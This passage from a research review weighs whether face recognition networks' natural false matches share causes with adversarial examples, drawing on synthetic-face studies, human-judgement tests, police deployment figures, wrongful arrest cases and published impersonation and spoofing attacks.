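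These figures are not directly comparable, because each run of the search had up to 200 rounds in which to find a failure. A second experiment, with 60 settings for shape and texture and two for pose, allows a rough correction. One of 1,000 random faces failed, so 200 random faces would include a failure about 18% of the time. The search found one in 51% of runs. It helped, but by less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

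Most of the settings described the head itself, so the program was mainly searching for invented people who are hard to match to themselves, the "goats" of the previous section. Many of the failing faces had long noses, tucked-in jaws, very pale or very dark skin, or different left and right halves. A tucked-in jaw is hard to see from the front but obvious from the side, so missing information can explain such a failure without any hidden pattern.

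In one check that involved real photographs, Ruiz and colleagues trained three networks on CASIA-WebFace and tested them on simulated heads. One network was trained on the whole collection, one without faces turned far to the left, and one without faces turned far to the right. When the simulated head was in full profile on the side missing from training, the two weakened networks gave similarity scores 0.18 and 0.16 lower than the network trained on the whole collection. From the front, all three scored almost the same. The simulator can therefore reveal a weakness caused by gaps in real training data.

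However, they did not show that people who resemble the failing simulated faces also cause errors in real photographs. They call this a major limitation, and point out that faces vary in so many ways that a close real match for a simulated face is almost impossible to find.

### Regions and isolated points

A failure matters more for ordinary use if similar pictures fail too. Let $u$ stand for the settings of a photograph, $p(u)$ for how often they occur in practice, and $F$ for the set of settings that cause an error. The natural error rate is then

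$$P(\text{error})=\int_F p(u)\,du$$

If $F$ includes a broad range of common poses and expressions, ordinary photographs will sometimes fall inside it. If $F$ consists of isolated points, the integral is zero and almost no photograph will match one, although an attacker can still try to produce one that does.

Adversarial noise is close to the second case because an attacker fits it to one image and one network (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*). Slightly different versions of the noise usually work too, but they rarely arise by chance.

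Ruiz and colleagues looked for regions of failure by starting from a failing face and testing its neighbours on a grid of settings. Whenever a neighbour failed, they tested its neighbours too, until they had mapped the whole connected region. They varied one shape setting and one texture setting, and compared a neutral frontal face with an open-mouthed profile. One of the four networks, an ArcFace model, had a connected region of failures, and the other three had no failures in this test.

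That is weak support for their hypothesis that such failures usually form regions. A region may also cover a wide range of two settings and still be a tiny share of all possible combinations. If a failure required each of 62 settings to be in a particular half of its range, it would occur in only about 2 in $10^{19}$ combinations.

Random sampling is better evidence because it can only find failures that occupy a reasonable share of the space. In the experiment with 62 settings, uniform sampling found failures for three of the four networks, at rates of 0.1% to 0.2%. Wider sampling, which produced more extreme faces, found failures for all four, at rates of 0.2% to 2.3%. But real faces and poses don't follow either distribution, so these rates don't estimate how often the networks fail in practice.

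The StyleGAN experiments support the same conclusion. A random starting change followed by a single step of the attack fooled ArcFace on 0.8% of faces, and at least one of 20 such attempts fooled it on 6.8%. If every face had been equally vulnerable, that second figure would have been about 15%. The easily reached failures therefore seem to be concentrated in a minority of faces. A purely random change would probably succeed less often, because even one step of the attack moves the face towards failure.

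*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) showed that ordinary adversarial examples fall outside the set of natural-looking images, but that an attacker can also find examples within it. Robustness to the examples within the set was clearly related to accuracy on new images. If this holds for faces, failures under changes of pose or expression should be a better guide to natural errors than failures under pixel noise.

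### Does the altered face still show the same person?

The main objection to these searches is that the generator may turn the face into someone else's, in which case the network would be right to reject it. Pérez and colleagues used their own judgement to limit the changes, and they acknowledge that some altered faces, especially children's, no longer looked like the same person. In the simulator, changing pose and light cannot change the identity, because separate settings fix the head's shape and texture, but the images are less realistic.

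Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, tested the objection with people. Their attack, BoundStyle, starts from a real photograph. It finds a latent code that reproduces the photograph in a newer version of StyleGAN, adjusts the generator to improve the copy, and then moves the code up to a chosen distance in any direction. The researchers tested seven networks on 216 mated pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, at a false match rate of 1%. They also showed pairs from both collections to 181 people. The table gives the percentage of mated pairs accepted, averaged over the seven networks.

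| Size of edit | People | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 85 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 65 | 93 | 81 |
| 1.5 | 57 | 86 | 73 |
| 2 | 48 | 74 | 60 |
| 3 | 33 | 46 | 37 |

The networks accepted more of the altered pairs than people did at every edit size, even though the attack targeted the networks. The most common changes included ageing, pose and lighting, but also nose shape and face width, which help people tell faces apart. Many of the networks' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable decisions. People misjudged 15% of the unedited pairs, but their unreliability with strangers doesn't explain why their acceptance fell by another 20 points with the smallest edit. A stricter test would count only failures on pairs that most people still accept.

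Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, came closer to this. They varied pose, light, expression and age in fixed steps, rather than searching for failures, to produce 10,200 synthetic faces. Nine people judged each of 48,000 pairs. The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair counted as one person, regardless of what the generator was meant to produce.

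Pose and expression affected the three recognition networks more than age and lighting did, but in the StyleGAN search, changing age caused errors on more faces than changing pose or smile. The studies changed each attribute by different amounts, so neither ranking is a general measure of which attributes cause the most errors. Because people might recognise a repeated hairstyle instead of a face, Liang and colleagues also tested faces with the hair removed and found similar trends.

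A recognition network is a poor substitute for human judges here. *ID-Booth* (2025), which generates training photographs with a diffusion model (a generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise), uses ArcFace scores to assess whether pictures of one invented person are consistent. Filtering test pictures this way would tend to remove the ones that ArcFace gets wrong.

### Visible changes that hide pixel noise

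An attack that visibly changes a face may still fool a network because of noise too faint to notice. Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, which alters faces with a diffusion model. Standard filters that remove fine noise, such as JPEG compression, raised a network's accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 31.5 percentage points and against BoundStyle by no more than 6. DiffPrivate had evidently added faint adversarial noise along with the visible changes.

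BoundStyle also transferred better than DiffPrivate on LFW. Its success rate on other networks averaged 76% of its rate on the network it targeted, compared with 43% for DiffPrivate. Networks thus share more of the failures caused by visible changes, as one would expect if the altered face really is harder to recognise or no longer shows the same person.

The researchers then retrained a network on faces altered by BoundStyle, with and without added pixel noise. At an edit size of 2, accuracy on LFW rose from 70.8% to 83.8% without the noise and 84.3% with it. Adding the noise changed accuracy against BoundStyle by about one point or less at every size, but improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points. Another defence, training on adversarial patches, helped against DiffPrivate but lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6 points at the largest edit size.

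This is some of the most direct evidence from face recognition that sensitivity to pixel noise and sensitivity to visible changes are largely separate. It does not show whether either kind of training reduces natural errors. Accuracy on the unedited LFW pairs rose from 99.1% to 99.5%, a difference of one pair out of 216.

### How well synthetic faces stand in for real ones

For synthetic faces to reveal natural errors, networks should behave similarly on synthetic and real photographs. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj (2025) combined StyleGAN with a diffusion model to control pose, lighting and expression in 10,000 faces, and reported a correlation of about 0.85 between synthetic and real results.

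Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, testing 24 networks on 12 synthetic collections and seven real ones. They ranked the networks on each collection and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). For MorphFace and Vec2Face, agreement with the rankings from the real collections averaged 0.87. It averaged −0.52 for ControlFace10k and 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE, both designed for testing.

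The type of generator doesn't explain the difference, since ControlFace10k came from a diffusion model and Vec2Face did not. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) did find, however, that diffusion methods were consistently better than older generators at producing varied pictures that preserve identity.

Agreement was weaker when Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the threshold high enough to exclude every false match. The rankings for MorphFace and Vec2Face then agreed with the real ones at 0.79 and 0.77, about as well as the real collections agreed with one another. But the false non-match rate on either collection differed from the real ones by an average of 24 percentage points. In most collections, the most similar of only 3,000 non-mated pairs sets this threshold, and the researchers suspect that very similar strangers are unnaturally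 distributed in synthetic data. The best synthetic collections are therefore good for comparing networks but less reliable for studying rare false matches. The searches by Ruiz, Shapira and their colleagues don't provide evidence about false matches, because they tested only pairs meant to show the same person.

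## False matches by commercial and deployed systems

Synthetic faces are a poor guide to rare false matches, so better evidence has to come from real photographs and commercial software. If people make the same false match as the software, that suggests the error came from a real resemblance between the faces.

### Errors that people also make

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* describes such a test of four commercial algorithms, each with a false non-match rate of 1% or less. The researchers found the thresholds at which each algorithm had a false match rate of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. They ran 8,973,535 comparisons of 2,087 people, about 2.2 million per algorithm, and sorted the false matches into the three bands between those thresholds. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

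Each of the 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from a single algorithm, nine false matches and three mated pairs, without knowing what the algorithm had decided. They answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. For the false matches, the table gives the percentage of answers on the "same person" side, with "not sure" counted as "different". The figures for individual algorithms are calculated from the study's measures of sensitivity and response bias.

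| FMR band | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 16 | 24 | 29 | 17 | 21 |

People more often mistook two strangers for one person when the commercial algorithms gave the pair a higher score. Patterns invisible to people would not produce this trend, so visible resemblance must contribute to the scores. Sensitivity, which is zero when people cannot tell pairs of the same person from pairs of strangers, fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. It is between 1.64 and 1.75 on the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose developers chose difficult pairs with the help of experts and volunteers. The pairs in the strictest band were therefore harder to judge than the pairs in that test.

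Even in the strictest band, people rejected about four fifths of the false matches. This does not show that four fifths came from hidden patterns, because the volunteers also rejected a third of the mated pairs, and may have leaned towards "different" because most of the pairs they saw were of different people. The average acceptance rate of 21% could mean that nearly everybody accepted one pair in five, or that a fifth of the volunteers accepted each pair. The study also included no low-scoring pairs of strangers for comparison, so it is unclear how often people would have accepted an ordinary non-mated pair.

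The algorithms differed even though their FMRs were the same. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely more than others on the features that people use. If so, the false matches of algorithms A and D would be a better place to look for hidden patterns than those of C. But each algorithm's figure in the table is based on only three pairs, so one pair can change it considerably. For example, algorithm C would reach 29% if volunteers accepted one pair of lookalikes 55% of the time and the other two pairs 16% of the time. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, so the ratings of those pairs are precise, but three pairs may not represent the algorithm's other false matches.

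Taking the top three pairs also samples the bands unevenly. Each algorithm should have about 2,000 comparisons in the loosest band and about 20 in the strictest, so the study sampled a tiny, extreme part of the loosest band and a sizable share of the strictest. The results describe pairs near the upper edge of each band, and people would probably find the rest easier.

The study used sharp, frontal photographs, which ruled out errors from blur and pose, and it left out twins, the most obvious lookalikes. Hidden patterns should therefore be easier to find among the remaining false matches, but resemblance still had a visible effect. Deployed systems would also make other kinds of errors because of poor photographs and close relatives.

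Three of the pairs in the strictest band appeared in the surveys of two algorithms. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because if each of the four algorithms had drawn its three pairs at random from 2.2 million, the chance of any overlap would have been about 1 in 40,000. Some pairs of strangers evidently get high similarity scores from more than one commercial algorithm, as they would if their faces really looked alike. But shared training data or reliance on the same fragile pattern could have the same effect, and the study did not give separate human ratings for the three pairs.

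The overlap also doesn't measure how many errors the algorithms share. A pair in one algorithm's top three might be missing from the second survey because it ranked fourth in the other algorithm's band or scored above the one-in-a-million threshold. Computing error consistency would require every algorithm's decision on the same full set of pairs.

### Language models as reviewers

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested language models that can read images on the errors of AdaFace, an open-source face recognition network, in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 pairs of photos from the LFW collection, including 50 of AdaFace's false matches and 50 of its false non-matches. When they asked only whether each pair showed the same person, GPT-4o was right every time.

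GPT-4o's answers changed with the wording of the question. When it was given AdaFace's score, told that the pair was a match and asked for an explanation, it rejected only 6 of the 50 false matches. It attributed one false match to eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. When asked neutrally about the same pair, it pointed to differences in the jaw, brows, nose and eye spacing. GPT-4o had no access to AdaFace's internal calculations, so neither explanation is evidence of which features AdaFace used.

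The examples are more useful for finding faults that anyone can check. Some errors involved cluttered backgrounds, covered faces or poor crops. In some cases the face detector had picked out the wrong person, so the network compared the wrong faces. Those errors have nothing to do with fragile features. Another false match, with a score of 0.24, paired a man in a cap with a woman with long, light hair. A hidden pattern might explain this match, but so might real similarities between the small central parts of the two faces.

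GPT-4o did less well on IJB-S, a harder collection. It correctly rejected 68% of 2,000 non-mated pairs that AdaFace had scored highly, while Grok-4, a model from xAI, rejected 26%. In one false match, with a score of 0.79, both photographs showed a strict side view, blonde hair and the same lighting. A side view hides most of the features that distinguish two people, so missing information is a plausible cause. GPT-4o's perfect result on LFW may also be partly due to the many public figures in that collection, whom it could have recognized from its training data.

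Sony and colleagues also found that combining networks reduced errors. On the IJB-B collection, at an FMR of one in a million, AdaFace accepted 72.6% of mated comparisons. BLIP2, a general model trained on pictures and text, accepted only 55.5%, but averaging information from the two scores raised this to 83.3%. The combination would have helped little if both networks had given their highest scores to the same non-mated pairs. Many of AdaFace's highest-scoring non-mated pairs therefore seem to depend on its training and the image information it uses. On IJB-S the gain was much smaller, from 87.4% to 89.0%.

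### Accuracy in tests and on the street

The best algorithms now make few errors in formal tests. Sony and colleagues cite NIST results from June 2025 in which the leading algorithm missed 0.07% of mated pairs of visa photographs at an FMR of one in 10,000. On less controlled pictures from border kiosks, the leading algorithm missed 3.4% at an FMR of one in 100,000. The stricter threshold explains part of the difference, but picture quality also matters.

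A deployed system can be far behind the leading systems. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition* reports that police in New South Wales had used Cognitec's algorithm since 2011 without buying any updates, and eventually switched it off.

Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. Three police forces have published enough to calculate what share of the alerts were wrong:

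| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, Champions League final, 2017 | Not given | 2,470 | 2,297 | 93% |
| Essex, 2023 to 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% |

The Cardiff figures come from ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate*. South Wales Police blamed poor watchlist pictures, an old algorithm and inexperience. The force's watchlist held half a million images. In Essex, the watchlists for all 38 deployments contained 1,322 people in total, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Cardiff and Essex differ in too many ways to tell from these figures how much each difference contributed.

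The last row comes from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The force divides its 9 false alerts by all the faces scanned and reports an error rate of 0.00065%. This is a fair measure of the risk to a random passer-by, but the relevant figure for an officer who receives an alert is the share of alerts that are wrong, about 3%. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports an interim count in September of 8 false alerts among 209, or 3.8%. Only one of the next 83 was false. With so few errors, chance alone could explain this drop, and the 95% Wilson interval for the final figure is 1.6% to 5.8%.

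In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), the head of Civil Liberties Australia disputes the official error rate, arguing that the real rate will be known only after the courts have heard the cases of the 122 people arrested. But courts decide guilt, and a system can correctly recognise someone who is later acquitted. The police commissioner says that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest.

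The police watchlist contained about 4,000 people early in the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If it stayed that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons and produced one false alert for about every 600 million. An FMR of one in a million would have produced about 5,500 false alerts. The nine errors were therefore much rarer than those in even the strictest band in the study of commercial algorithms. They might involve closer lookalikes or quirks of the camera images, but we can't tell which from the published totals. The totals also exclude false non-matches, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without causing an alert.

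### What went wrong in known wrongful arrests

Police also use face recognition to suggest a name for an unknown suspect. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on incorrect results. The count includes only known cases and is not an error rate. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, one of the 15, in 2021, but her case became public only in 2026. Florida's shared system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month.

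In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police searched for him using an officer's phone photographs of a screen showing the surveillance video. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned from the camera. The face recognition system returned Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a "93% match". Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

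If the allegations are right, information missing from the image probably contributed to the false match. Photographing a screen adds glare and distorts colour, and a poor image can resemble many people. A similarity score expressed as a percentage isn't the probability that two photographs show the same person.

The gallery's size made a lookalike more likely. Florida's system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, nearly 10,000 times as many as the Western Australian watchlist. If every comparison were independent and the system used a threshold, an FMR of one in a million would produce about 38 false matches per search on average. With 4,000 images, about one search in 250 would produce a false match. The most similar stranger among tens of millions should also look more like the suspect than anyone among the 2,087 people in the commercial test.

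Such resemblance weakens the human checks that follow. Police showed a restaurant manager six photographs, and she was certain that Dillon was the man. But the software had selected him because he looked like the suspect, while the police had chosen the other five people because they looked like Dillon. He was therefore likely to be the best match whether or not he was guilty. The ACLU of Florida reports that witnesses made this kind of mistake in more than half of the 15 cases. Dillon had also told the police about a scar from his hairline to his nose, which a human reviewer can use even if an algorithm ignores it.

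Jalil Richardson's case may involve a closer resemblance. Investigators in Jacksonville searched with surveillance footage of a man who had sold a stolen car, and the search returned Richardson as an "85% match". The buyer and the buyer's brother had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and both picked Richardson from lineups, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. Time cards showed he had been at work in North Carolina, some 400 miles away. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 86 days in jail.

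There is some doubt about the search. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* cites a television report that a deputy compared the footage with a fake identity card from the sale. If the card carried Richardson's photograph, the police could have found him through the card rather than through a chance resemblance.

Wrongful arrests also give a biased picture of how face recognition fails, because a false match usually has to convince people before it leads to an arrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 false matches, of which 100 are between lookalikes and 900 are between people who look different. If officers and witnesses accept half of the lookalike matches and 1% of the others, they will accept 50 lookalike matches and 9 others. Lookalikes would then account for 85% of the accepted matches but only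 10% of all false matches. Errors caused by hidden patterns could therefore be common even if they rarely reach the news.

### When the match is correct but the suspect is wrong

A face search can lead to a wrongful arrest even when the match is correct. In another Jacksonville case, which Payne (2026) investigated in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, a sex offender took two photographs from another man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, a 38-year-old father, but the police assumed that he had sent them and arrested him.

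The arrest of Angela Lipps may have started with the same assumption. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud and searched Clearview AI, a database with billions of pictures, for the face on a fake identity card. The search returned Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she has never been to Fargo. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief says his detectives wrongly believed their colleagues had also searched with the surveillance pictures. He points out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it.

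Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, and that Lipps became a suspect. She spent more than five months in custody. The public accounts don't establish whose face was on the card. The software was right if the face was hers, but if it was someone else's, the software made a false match and the detective repeated the mistake with the video.

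These distinctions matter for any test of a common cause. In the case of the stolen Facebook photographs, the system correctly matched a mated pair. If a researcher listed this as a false match and then removed it with a tiny change, the result would be an ordinary dodging attack rather than a corrected error. Cases of weak human checking also need separate treatment, because a careless lineup explains why police arrested someone but not why the software returned that person's photograph.

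### Why the records rarely permit an adversarial test

No study appears to have measured the adversarial distance of errors made by a deployed system. Public records rarely include the photographs, scores and software details that such a measurement would need.

In Dillon's case, the ACLU of Florida alleges that the officer who ran the search passed on a name and a percentage, but not the number of candidates, their scores or any warning about the image. The gallery system uses algorithms from the company Idemia, according to Biometric Update, but knowing the company isn't enough to identify the version or get access to its gradient. Another defendant, Willie Allen Lynch, argued that the same system had falsely matched him in 2015, but he couldn't get enough material before his trial to challenge how it worked.

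The search may happen outside the police investigation. The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* explains that a bank investigator sent a suspect's picture to a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name, which the bank gave to detectives. According to the ACLU of Maryland, Maryland police then concealed that they had relied on the result when they applied for warrants. Before studying the error, a researcher would have to find out who ran the search and with which software.

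Reports on live trials give more detail, but mostly as totals. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the watchlist size, the threshold, and the numbers of faces, correct alerts and incorrect alerts for each deployment. It contains no photographs or individual scores, so readers can't calculate how far above the threshold (0.64 at Holyhead, for example) an alert scored.

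Privacy rules also remove some of the evidence. The Western Australia Police Force deletes the data of every passer-by who causes no alert. It deletes biometric data after each deployment and keeps details of alerts only where an investigation or complaint requires them. This protects more than a million people whom the police had no reason to identify, but researchers cannot compare the nine false alerts with strangers who scored just below the threshold.

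Deployed systems sometimes use public networks, whose gradients researchers can compute. For example, the New South Wales police adopted the open-source network FaceNet for a specialist unit in 2018. To study the unit's errors, researchers would still need the photographs from its failed searches, as well as details of which trained version it used and how it prepared the images.

The false matches in the commercial study are more practical to start with, because Edakoth and colleagues know who the people are, have sharp photographs of them and can get scores from all four algorithms. An attack that uses only those scores could estimate the adversarial distance of each false match and of mated pairs with the same score margin.

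## What a correlation would change in judging the risk

If natural errors and adversarial examples share causes, the operator of a face recognition system can learn about the system's security from its ordinary mistakes. A bank could find the customers whom the system mistakes for other people and add an extra check to their accounts before anyone attacks them. A repair could also reduce both kinds of error. For example, retraining a network to ignore a fragile texture might prevent some accidental matches and make impersonation harder.

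If the causes are separate, a low natural error rate is weak evidence of security. A supplier could halve a system's false match rate (FMR) and leave it just as easy to attack. The two can diverge widely. When Rozsa and colleagues retrained their attribute networks, the networks became much easier to fool while their error rate barely changed.

Even if natural errors and adversarial examples share a cause, one repair might not be enough. Tong and colleagues retrained five networks with a defence designed for patterned eyeglass frames and similar objects, then tested them against several attacks. Retraining FaceNet cut the success of patterned face masks from 100% to 24%, but helped much less against eyeglass frames and stickers. With VGGFace, it worked well against frames and stickers but poorly against masks. A repair that works against one engineered attack but not another may well miss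 natural errors too.

### Averages and chosen inputs

A correlation can show which pairs of photographs are weakest, but not how weak they are. Suppose a researcher ranks 1,000 pairs by how often they fail naturally and again by adversarial distance, and the two rankings agree perfectly. If a new network makes every distance ten times larger, the rankings will still agree perfectly, even though every attack needs ten times as much change.

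The FMR is also an average over photographs that people happen to take, whereas an attacker chooses what to submit. For a person with reference photograph $x_r$, let $p(x)$ describe how often a stranger's photograph $x$ occurs, and let $A$ be the set of images an attacker is able to produce. Then

$$\text{FMR}=\int \mathbf{1}\big[s(x,x_r)\ge\tau\big]\,p(x)\,dx,\qquad \text{an attack is possible if}\quad \max_{x\in A}s(x,x_r)\ge\tau$$

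A bank's face recognition system can have a false match rate of one in a million for every customer, even if the highest score an attacker could reach against each customer is above the match threshold.

Networks with the same false match rate (FMR) can differ greatly in their vulnerability to impersonation, so the FMR alone is not enough to judge that risk. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) reports the results of running the same impersonation attack on several networks, each set to an estimated FMR of one in a million. The attack succeeded for 89% of the people targeted on one network, 33% on another, and 0.13% on a third, whose training made its embeddings differ from those of public networks.

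A strong correlation could help an attacker who can choose a victim. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time against the tenth of customers who are most often confused with others, and 10% of the time against the rest. An attacker who picks victims at random would succeed 15% of the time, but one who targets only the most often confused customers would succeed four times as often. The bank can use the same knowledge to protect those customers if it records its natural errors and keeps the records from the attacker.

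### Rare errors and deliberate attempts

The expected harm from any kind of failure is the number of attempts, times the chance that each one causes an error, times the harm each error does. The following example uses invented numbers, except for the attack's success rate, which is the lowest that Kim and colleagues measured on a network without special defences.

A company checks identities online 100 million times a year. In 10,000 of these checks, somebody tries to pass as another person without any technical trick. Ten more attempts use an engineered image. A wrong acceptance costs $10,000 and a wrong rejection costs $2 in staff time.

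| Kind of failure | Attempts a year | Chance of error | Expected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural false match | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | $100 |
| Natural false non-match | about 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Engineered impersonation | 10 | 33% | 3.3 | $33,000 |

Ten skilled attackers do 330 times as much damage as 10,000 unskilled impostors. Reducing the FMR to a tenth of its current value would save the company $90 a year. If the same repair also reduced the attack's success rate to a tenth, it would save another $29,700 a year. For this company, almost all the benefit of repairing a shared cause would come from reducing successful attacks.

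Natural errors still cost more overall, because the system wrongly rejects so many honest customers. The attacks would cost more only if there were 61 attackers instead of ten. If a separate check for live faces stopped 97% of the attacks, their expected cost would fall to about $1,000, which is still ten times the cost of natural false matches.

In a police search, by contrast, natural false matches are the main danger, because each could put an innocent person under suspicion. Suppose the police make 10,000 searches a year for people who are not in a gallery of one million, again with an FMR of one in a million. By the formula for searches, 63% of them, or 6,300, will return at least one wrong person even with no attacker. Someone who wanted to escape such a search would use dodging, and the harm would be a missed suspect.

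These results depend most on the number of attackers and their chance of success. Researchers have measured success in many experiments, but they know much less about how often anyone attempts an attack.

### How well engineered attacks work

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a 2021 study, Tong and colleagues tested dodging on networks that chose among 100 known people. They used either faint noise over the whole picture or digitally added eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks with patterns on them. Against the largest ArcFace network, eyeglass frames succeeded 3% of the time when the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training data, 26% when the attacker knew only the design, and 98% when the attacker knew both. Faint noise succeeded 81% of the time even when the attacker knew neither.

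They also attacked two networks that compare embeddings, as most deployed systems do, again without inside knowledge. Eyeglass frames worked much better than on the same two network designs in the first test, rising from 23% to 79% for VGGFace and from 13% to 54% for FaceNet. Faint noise worked less well, falling from 40% to 26% for VGGFace and from 83% to 55% for FaceNet. Each test used only 100 photographs, and nobody wore the objects in front of a camera, where creases, lighting and movement could have weakened the effect.

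People may not notice the faint noise. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested four dodging attacks that learn from a system's responses. They paid online workers to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, and took the majority answer for each picture. They conclude that no attack both succeeded every time and escaped human notice. But one attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the majority was right about only 54 of 100 pictures, close to guessing. Its practical weakness was that it needed about 1,700 trial images per face on average, which a service could detect or block.

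Kim and colleagues' attack needs far fewer queries. The attacker knows nothing about how the target system works internally and has no photograph of the victim, but the system must return a score for how similar each submitted picture is to the victim's stored face. With at most 100 of these scores, the researchers could generate a picture that the system usually accepted as the victim.

The researchers tested Amazon's Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99 out of 100, the level Amazon recommends for police use. Rekognition accepted the generated pictures as matches for 92.8% of the faces from the LFW collection, and for 95.2% and 96.9% of those from two other collections. The higher threshold almost completely stopped an earlier attack that also used 100 scores, which succeeded for only 0.33% of the LFW faces when the researchers repeated it.

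The pictures are complete synthetic faces rather than photographs with faint noise added, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They look different from the victims, and a person who compared them with the stored photographs would probably reject many of them. But they show that a commercial system can give extremely high scores to pairs of faces that do not closely resemble each other, which also happens in some natural false matches.

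The experiment left out several obstacles. The researchers sent image files straight to the software, so the pictures didn't have to work after being printed and captured by a camera, or pass a check for live faces. A service that answers only yes or no would also withhold the scores, although an employee with access to them might misuse them. The FMR of one in a million on the open-source networks is an estimate. Each threshold calculation compared 4,096 people with one another, or about 8.4 million pairs, so the eight or so highest-scoring pairs determined the result. The researchers averaged 1,000 such calculations to make the estimate more stable.

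Kim and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often against two of the open-source networks, which they attacked from outside (85% and 89%), than against the network they had full access to (77%). They attribute this to unevenly spread embeddings. When they attacked a network of the same basic design whose training spreads embeddings more evenly, success fell to 41%. Regions crowded with embeddings may also cause natural false matches, as the work on master faces suggested, so the two kinds of error may share a cause.

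Even spreading is therefore a good candidate for reducing both kinds of failure. A researcher could test this by setting the networks to the same FMR and comparing their false non-match rates on ordinary photographs. If the evenly spread network missed fewer genuine matches as well as resisting more attacks, the case for a shared cause would be stronger. If it missed more genuine matches, the operator would have to trade convenience for security.

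### Attacks that don't need a recognition error

Some attacks succeed even though the recognition network is right. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), Cao, Zhu and colleagues showed printed portraits to a camera under coloured light. They targeted the anti-spoofing model, which decides whether a live person is in front of the camera. It accepted 7% of the prints in ordinary light and 96% in the coloured light that worked best for the attack. Under that light, 88% of attempts passed the complete laboratory system, which also included an image-quality check and the face match.

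The last step was a correct match, because each portrait showed the person the attacker was impersonating. A perfect recognition network would have made the same match. A connection between natural false matches and adversarial examples therefore could not help an operator predict or prevent this attack.

Commercial products resisted it much better: in a test with 500 photographs, the anti-spoofing models of two unnamed companies accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. The researchers couldn't tune the light to either product and used random colours, so an attacker who could tune it might do better. But they left out the products' other safeguards, such as a requirement to show the area around the face, where the edges of the paper would be visible.

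Even a 3.2% success rate could be too high if a system allows unlimited attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 48%. Repeated attempts with the same portrait are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a limit on failed attempts is easy to add and helps whatever the cause of the weakness.

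Cao and colleagues also asked 40 people who work in industry which attacks worried them. 78% considered visible attacks more harmful than imperceptible ones, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. Half reported that customers had already complained about visible attacks. All 40 thought cheap equipment was important in judging a threat, while few cared about technical sophistication. More than half still warned against underestimating imperceptible attacks.

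The survey is limited evidence of risk because it collected opinions rather than counts of incidents. The researchers also recruited the respondents through an online marketplace and showed them examples that included the coloured-light attack and its success rate. Still, the answers support the argument that an attacker gains little from making a change invisible at an unattended door, where there is no guard to notice a strange light or a sheet of paper.

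### What attackers are known to do

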